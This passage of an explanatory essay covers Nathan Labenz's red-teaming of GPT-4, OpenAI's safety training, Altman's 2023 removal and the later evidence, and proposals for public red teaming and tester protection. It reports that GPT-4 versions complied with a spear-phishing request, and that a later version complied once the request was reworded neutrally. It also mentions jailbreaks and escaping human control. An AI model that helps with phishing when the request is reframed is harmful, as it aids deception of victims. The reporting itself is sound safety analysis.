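OpenAI describes a larger effort than the one Labenz saw. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, biological and nuclear risks, law, education and healthcare. The published acknowledgements name 41 people, including Labenz. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose fellow Heather Frase was a tester, also describes a group of 50. Labenz's figure of 30 is consistent with this if the group kept growing after he left.

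The company says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Labenz was there for roughly the first two. Most of what made the launch version safer came from additional training:

- Raters rewarded the model for refusing certain kinds of request and tried to get around its refusals, and OpenAI trained it on the results.
- A copy of GPT-4 compared the model's answers with written rules and classed each one, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive one or a harmful answer. Its verdict became part of the reward.
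- OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked very similar, and trained GPT-4 to answer these, so that it would not refuse too much.

Some of the prompts for this training came from the red team. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. That comparison does not show how much GPT-4 had improved on the version that alarmed Labenz. The company also acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

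Other testers' accounts were mixed. Paul Röttger, who worked on detecting toxic content and joined in the autumn, tried to get the model to produce content such as extremist recruitment messages. He told Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, that he reported harmful answers, OpenAI dealt with them, and he tested again. Labenz said he had not had this kind of exchange. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, was closer to Labenz's view. He argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. OpenAI wrote that its expert testing was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

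### Why Labenz came to trust OpenAI

After his removal, Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. A few weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. He tried his old red-team prompts on the first day. Users were already finding plenty of jailbreaks, but these now took some ingenuity, and the safeguards worked far better than those of the "safety" version. He wrote to the red team's staff to say he was relieved.

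He took the launch to mean that OpenAI was trying out its safeguards on a model that could do less harm. In November he presented this as the company's strategy, but in March he had said that it was his own inference and that nobody had told him so. OpenAI reports in the system card that it used data from ChatGPT and earlier models to make GPT-4 more accurate and harder to exploit, which partly supports his view.

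Labenz later advised OpenAI to tell its testers more, warning that people who saw such a model without hearing about the plans for it might become radicalised. The staff replied that they had learned a lot and would do some things differently. OpenAI kept using outside testers and described its methods in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

His opinion rose further during 2023. In January, Altman said publicly that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". Microsoft researchers published detailed studies of GPT-4, and Labenz said he would probably have worked much less hard if he had known about them. In July, OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House that included independent testing of their models before release, which Labenz had recommended in his red-team report. In August he told Wiblin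 that he could hardly imagine a better set of companies in the lead. He had feared in 2022 that OpenAI's safety work might be negligent, but he now thought it was serious, though perhaps still not adequate.

He was especially impressed by the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Labenz took the announcement as evidence that OpenAI was serious, though the company had not yet delivered on it. He valued the computing power at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundred million, and liked having a promise he could hold the company to. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote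 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

### The fault that remained

One of the problems Labenz reported in 2022 was that GPT-4 would carry out spear phishing, which means deceiving a particular person into giving away sensitive information. The problem remained when he told his story. His prompt told the model to do this in conversation with a victim, and he made the criminal purpose obvious so that the model would have every reason to refuse. GPT-4-early, the launch version and the June 2023 update all complied. He tested each new version and reported the result, and OpenAI thanked him each time. The version released at DevDay in November was the first to refuse, but it complied when he described the task in neutral terms.

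OpenAI knew about this kind of misuse. One of its expert testers had used GPT-4 to draft phishing emails to a company's employees. OpenAI says in the system card that it trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and monitored its use. Labenz once asked whether the company could detect phishing on a large scale, and got no answer. He believed it could have fixed the problem cheaply but had chosen to work on other things.

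This is probably true of the blatant prompt, which any rule against helping criminals should have caught. The neutral one is harder, because a request to win someone's trust and collect personal details may also come from a bank's customer service or a company training its staff to spot fraud. The example also covered only one kind of crime, and by then, as Labenz pointed out, people could do the same with freely available models that had no safeguards. But he had submitted the example in the format OpenAI asked for, and after more than a year he could find no sign that the company had made it a test new versions had to pass.

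## Whether the account explains Altman's removal

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company over the weekend, until the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. By Labenz's count about 750 employees, more than 95% of the staff, threatened to leave, including Sutskever. OpenAI announced Altman's return on the night of 21 November, hours after Labenz and Torenberg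 had recorded their episode. It also announced a new board made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### What Labenz inferred

Labenz thought his warning in 2022 had at most "planted a seed" for the dismissal, and he doubted that he was the only person to have raised such a concern. But the board's words about candour reminded him of the director who had not tried GPT-4. He was sure this person would have tried it if anyone had explained how much it mattered. He concluded that Altman had, on at least one occasion, left a director unaware of something the board needed to know. This seemed to fit a memo in which OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety (Fortune, 2023).

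The evidence for this was thin. The director had at least seen a demonstration of GPT-4. Altman may have played the model down, or the director may not have been curious enough. Labenz did not know what Altman had told the board, and in the essay he blamed the director too. He did not name the director, so his listeners could not tell whether this person still had a vote a year later, when the board had shrunk from nine members to six.

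Labenz offered other possible explanations in the essay, though he said he hated to speculate. Altman might have been raising money for other ventures without the board's knowledge. He might have pushed too hard against Toner over an academic paper she had co-written, as the New York Times had suggested. Or the board might have finally acted because of the GPT-4 Turbo model. OpenAI showed it at DevDay as a "preview", which suggested to Labenz that Altman had cut the usual review short to meet a deadline.

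He believed the directors had real reasons and had been asking the right questions. They had little or no pay and no shares in the company, and their job was to decide whom to trust with a technology that might endanger everyone. He compared this to the Cuban missile crisis, when in his telling President Kennedy alone resisted advice to attack. He argued that if so much could depend on one person, the board could not accept less than consistent candour.

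He could not understand why the directors had not explained their decision. They had not even tried to persuade the staff, and so had lost the support of nearly all of them. He thought they had used up their one emergency power, left Altman stronger than before and turned part of the technology industry against AI safety.

### What came out later

Labenz's explanation was that the directors had lost trust in Altman because he did not keep them properly informed, and that this mattered so much to them because of what they thought AI might become.

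Wiblin was the first to urge caution. When 80,000 Hours released his interview with Labenz in December 2023, he told listeners that basically every party had denied any specific dispute about safety or strategy, and that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with what journalists were finding. He suggested that the directors might still have doubted whether Altman treated the work with enough seriousness or integrity. The denials do not affect the first claim, but they weaken the second, at least in the form many people believed that November, that cautious directors had tried to stop a dangerous product.

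The law firm WilmerHale then investigated the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. These findings support the first claim and weaken the second. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the summary gives no examples of what Altman had or had not told the directors.

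Toner gave examples on a TED podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept her account. They pointed to WilmerHale's findings and added that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months.

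That is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that ChatGPT was a dangerous surprise, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the board heard about the launch from Twitter. Toner's account strongly supports Labenz's first claim. She saw the launch that had reassured Labenz about OpenAI as an example of how little Altman told the board.

The closest match to Labenz's account came in March 2025, when the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These events involved the model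 Labenz had tested and began at about the same time, and they support his first claim. They are also more serious than what he had inferred, because Hagey described Altman telling directors something false about GPT-4's safety review, while Labenz had imagined him letting them underestimate the model "probably without really lying".

Hagey also reported events that had little to do with GPT-4. In one, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board because of her paper, though McCauley had said no such thing. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought this alone justified the dismissal. He had concluded long before that Altman deserved to go, and he read Hagey's extract as proof that the dismissal was about ordinary misconduct and that the safety story was false. That weakens Labenz's second claim, although misleading the board about safety approvals is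 hard to classify as only ordinary misconduct or only a safety issue.

Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved. The deposition supports the general charge of dishonesty but does not cover what directors knew about GPT-4's abilities. Labenz had also guessed, in speaking to Wiblin, that a recent research breakthrough had probably alarmed Sutskever into acting. Sutskever's testimony at the 2026 trial counts against this guess, because he said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat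 With Musk*.

Musk's case accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission reached a jury in the spring of 2026, and his lawyers used the events of 2023 as evidence. Toner, one of the people who voted on Altman's dismissal, testified that a pattern of behaviour had led to it rather than any single act. According to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, she said she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had come to believe that Altman did not want to help it oversee him. Her account is almost exactly the same as Labenz's first claim.

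McCauley's testimony is the best evidence for the second. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described growing doubts about whether the board could really oversee the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Altman's honesty could have mattered more to the directors because of the importance of what he was building, even if they agreed that no product had prompted his removal.

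According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI previewed at DevDay. Labenz's passing guess about a shortened review was therefore closer to the recorded complaints than the story he built his episode on. His guess about Toner's paper was also closer.

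These witnesses testified under oath, but all of them had helped to remove Altman or supplied the evidence against him, so they had reason to defend their actions. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict does not settle who was right about Altman's removal, because the case was about whether OpenAI had wronged Musk.

### Why the board kept silent

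Labenz and Wiblin had none of this when they talked on 27 November 2023, and the board's silence puzzled them both. Wiblin could not see why directors worried about safety would not say so, when many people inside and outside OpenAI would have sympathised. Labenz offered three theories: lawyers might have told the directors to say nothing, the directors might have had a general loss of confidence that would sound weak in writing (an idea he credited to Mowshowitz), or they might have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a breakthrough. Labenz thought silence had been a mistake in every case, because even a weak explanation would have served the directors better than none.

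Hagey's reporting suggests a fourth reason for the board's silence. The directors had relied heavily on Murati and kept quiet largely to protect her as a source. But they did not explain themselves to her either, even when they asked her to run the company. She and other executives soon gave the board 30 minutes to explain or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. The wish to protect Murati makes the silence easier to understand, but the outcome supports Labenz's criticism of it, because the board lost the person it was trying to protect.

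### Whether OpenAI should have released GPT-4

Wiblin had doubted in late 2022 that releasing ChatGPT and then GPT-4 was good for the world. He thought the releases would attract money to the race for more powerful models and encourage other companies to release theirs quickly. By the time of the interview, he and Labenz had both come to agree with OpenAI's view.

Labenz argued that a developer needs data, computing power and an algorithm that can learn from them. The first two were growing whatever AI companies did, since people uploaded more video every year, and gamers and cryptocurrency miners had paid for much of the progress in chips. The algorithm seemed to him the easy part, because the code that defines a transformer can take fewer than 50 lines. If that design became illegal, he thought, researchers would soon find another that worked about as well. He therefore expected somebody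 to build powerful models before long. If the leading companies kept theirs hidden, the world would learn about them later and in one large jump. He thought it was better for people to encounter weaker systems first and find out how others would misuse them.

Wiblin added that the number of AI papers had been growing exponentially before GPT-4, so specialists already knew what was coming. The releases had got officials, lawyers and economists involved, who hadn't known. He thought safety and policy work had started so far behind that it might have gained proportionally more from the attention than work on making models more capable.

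The argument shows that secrecy could not have lasted. It is less convincing on whether a delay of a year or two would have helped, because neither man estimated how much investment the releases had brought forward. Labenz mentioned that ChatGPT's success had exceeded every guess inside OpenAI, which suggests the effect on competitors was large and nobody had planned for it. Both men also used these models daily and said how much they liked them.

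### Whether OpenAI should keep pursuing AGI

By then Labenz had few minor criticisms of OpenAI, but he had a major one about its focus on AGI. The company had recently rewritten its core values to put "AGI focus" first and to treat anything else as out of scope. He called this ideological because OpenAI was setting out to make something better than people at nearly everything, with no particular problem for it to solve and no reliable way to control it. He guessed that the company was at most three breakthroughs away from making it. He did not want OpenAI to stop research, but he wanted it to keep asking whether this was a sensible goal.

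Labenz suggested specialised systems as an alternative, following the researcher Eric Drexler, who had proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from many narrow services. OpenAI could offer 20 assistants, such as one for writing and another for code, each superhuman in its own field but with large gaps elsewhere. A system that cannot do most things would have more trouble escaping human control. Labenz admitted that this approach had drawbacks, because people liked ChatGPT for letting them ask anything, and training on everything had so far produced the strongest models.

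Wiblin thought narrow systems could buy a few years but were not a long-term solution, since somebody else would eventually build a general one. He also opposed a permanent ban, because future AIs might have experiences far richer than ours and he thought it would be selfish of humanity to rule that out forever. He was willing to accept some risk to allow such AIs, after a few more years of preparation. Labenz broadly agreed and said a couple of years was the shortest delay that made sense to him.

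They then discussed who could make OpenAI reconsider. Wiblin read from a column in which Ezra Klein argued that the board was supposed to be able to push the off button but turned out not to have one. Labenz replied that the staff now had that power. He said that if 5% of them, about 35 people, said publicly that something was wrong and offered to resign, the world would listen. Wiblin noted that this depended on engineers seeing such judgements as part of their job. He also pointed out that the off button had not been fairly tested, because the board never argued that anything should be switched off.

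Employees' financial interests complicate Labenz's idea, as he partly recognised. Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $90 billion, which gave them a reason to want the company intact and Altman back. Some of those most likely to object left later. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers had left, and that the company had used secret non-disclosure agreements, backed by the threat of taking away people's shares. Such agreements might have prevented employees who resigned from saying why.

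### Public red teaming and protection for testers

Labenz ended his essay with two proposals that drew on his time as a tester. The leading companies had promised to let outsiders examine their models but usually kept the findings confidential, and he thought the public had a right to know what the most powerful systems could do. He proposed that anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations could keep the training methods secret but would have to allow continuous public red teaming during training. He also wanted the government to establish that a company could not cut testers off for reporting concerns.

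The first proposal would catch problems before a company had finished a model and committed itself to selling it. But a model in training has few or no safeguards. Opening it to the public would give everyone something like the purely helpful model that had helped Labenz plan attacks, and the rule would apply only to models larger than the one he had judged too weak to cause a catastrophe. In the same essay, he called publishing the weights of such models almost certainly dangerous. Access through a company's servers is safer because the company can monitor users and block them, though it would still show competitors what was possible. Admitting only vetted testers would reduce both risks but make the testing much less public.

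Protection for testers is easier to defend. But companies need to keep unreleased products secret, and a company that could never remove a tester for talking might invite fewer testers. A narrower rule could protect reports to the board or a regulator and let the contract govern other disclosures. This rule would have covered Labenz's conversation with the director but not his earlier ones with friends.

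By late 2026 the first proposal had made little progress. None of the three state laws that use the 10^26 threshold opens a model to the public during training. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, when they release a model, how much outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. Developers have given selected testers more access than the law requires. In late 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published joint reports on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The reports gave the public some of the findings Labenz wanted it to have, but the institutes tested nearly finished models, by agreement with the companies.

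The second proposal has fared better, mostly for employees. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Such a channel would have got a warning to OpenAI's board without a private introduction. The law would not have protected Labenz, an unpaid outsider. The vetoed SB 1047 would have extended its protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

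The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, comes closer to what he asked for. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. But the promise is part of the code's rules on monitoring models after release, and Labenz lost his access about five months before GPT-4 came out.
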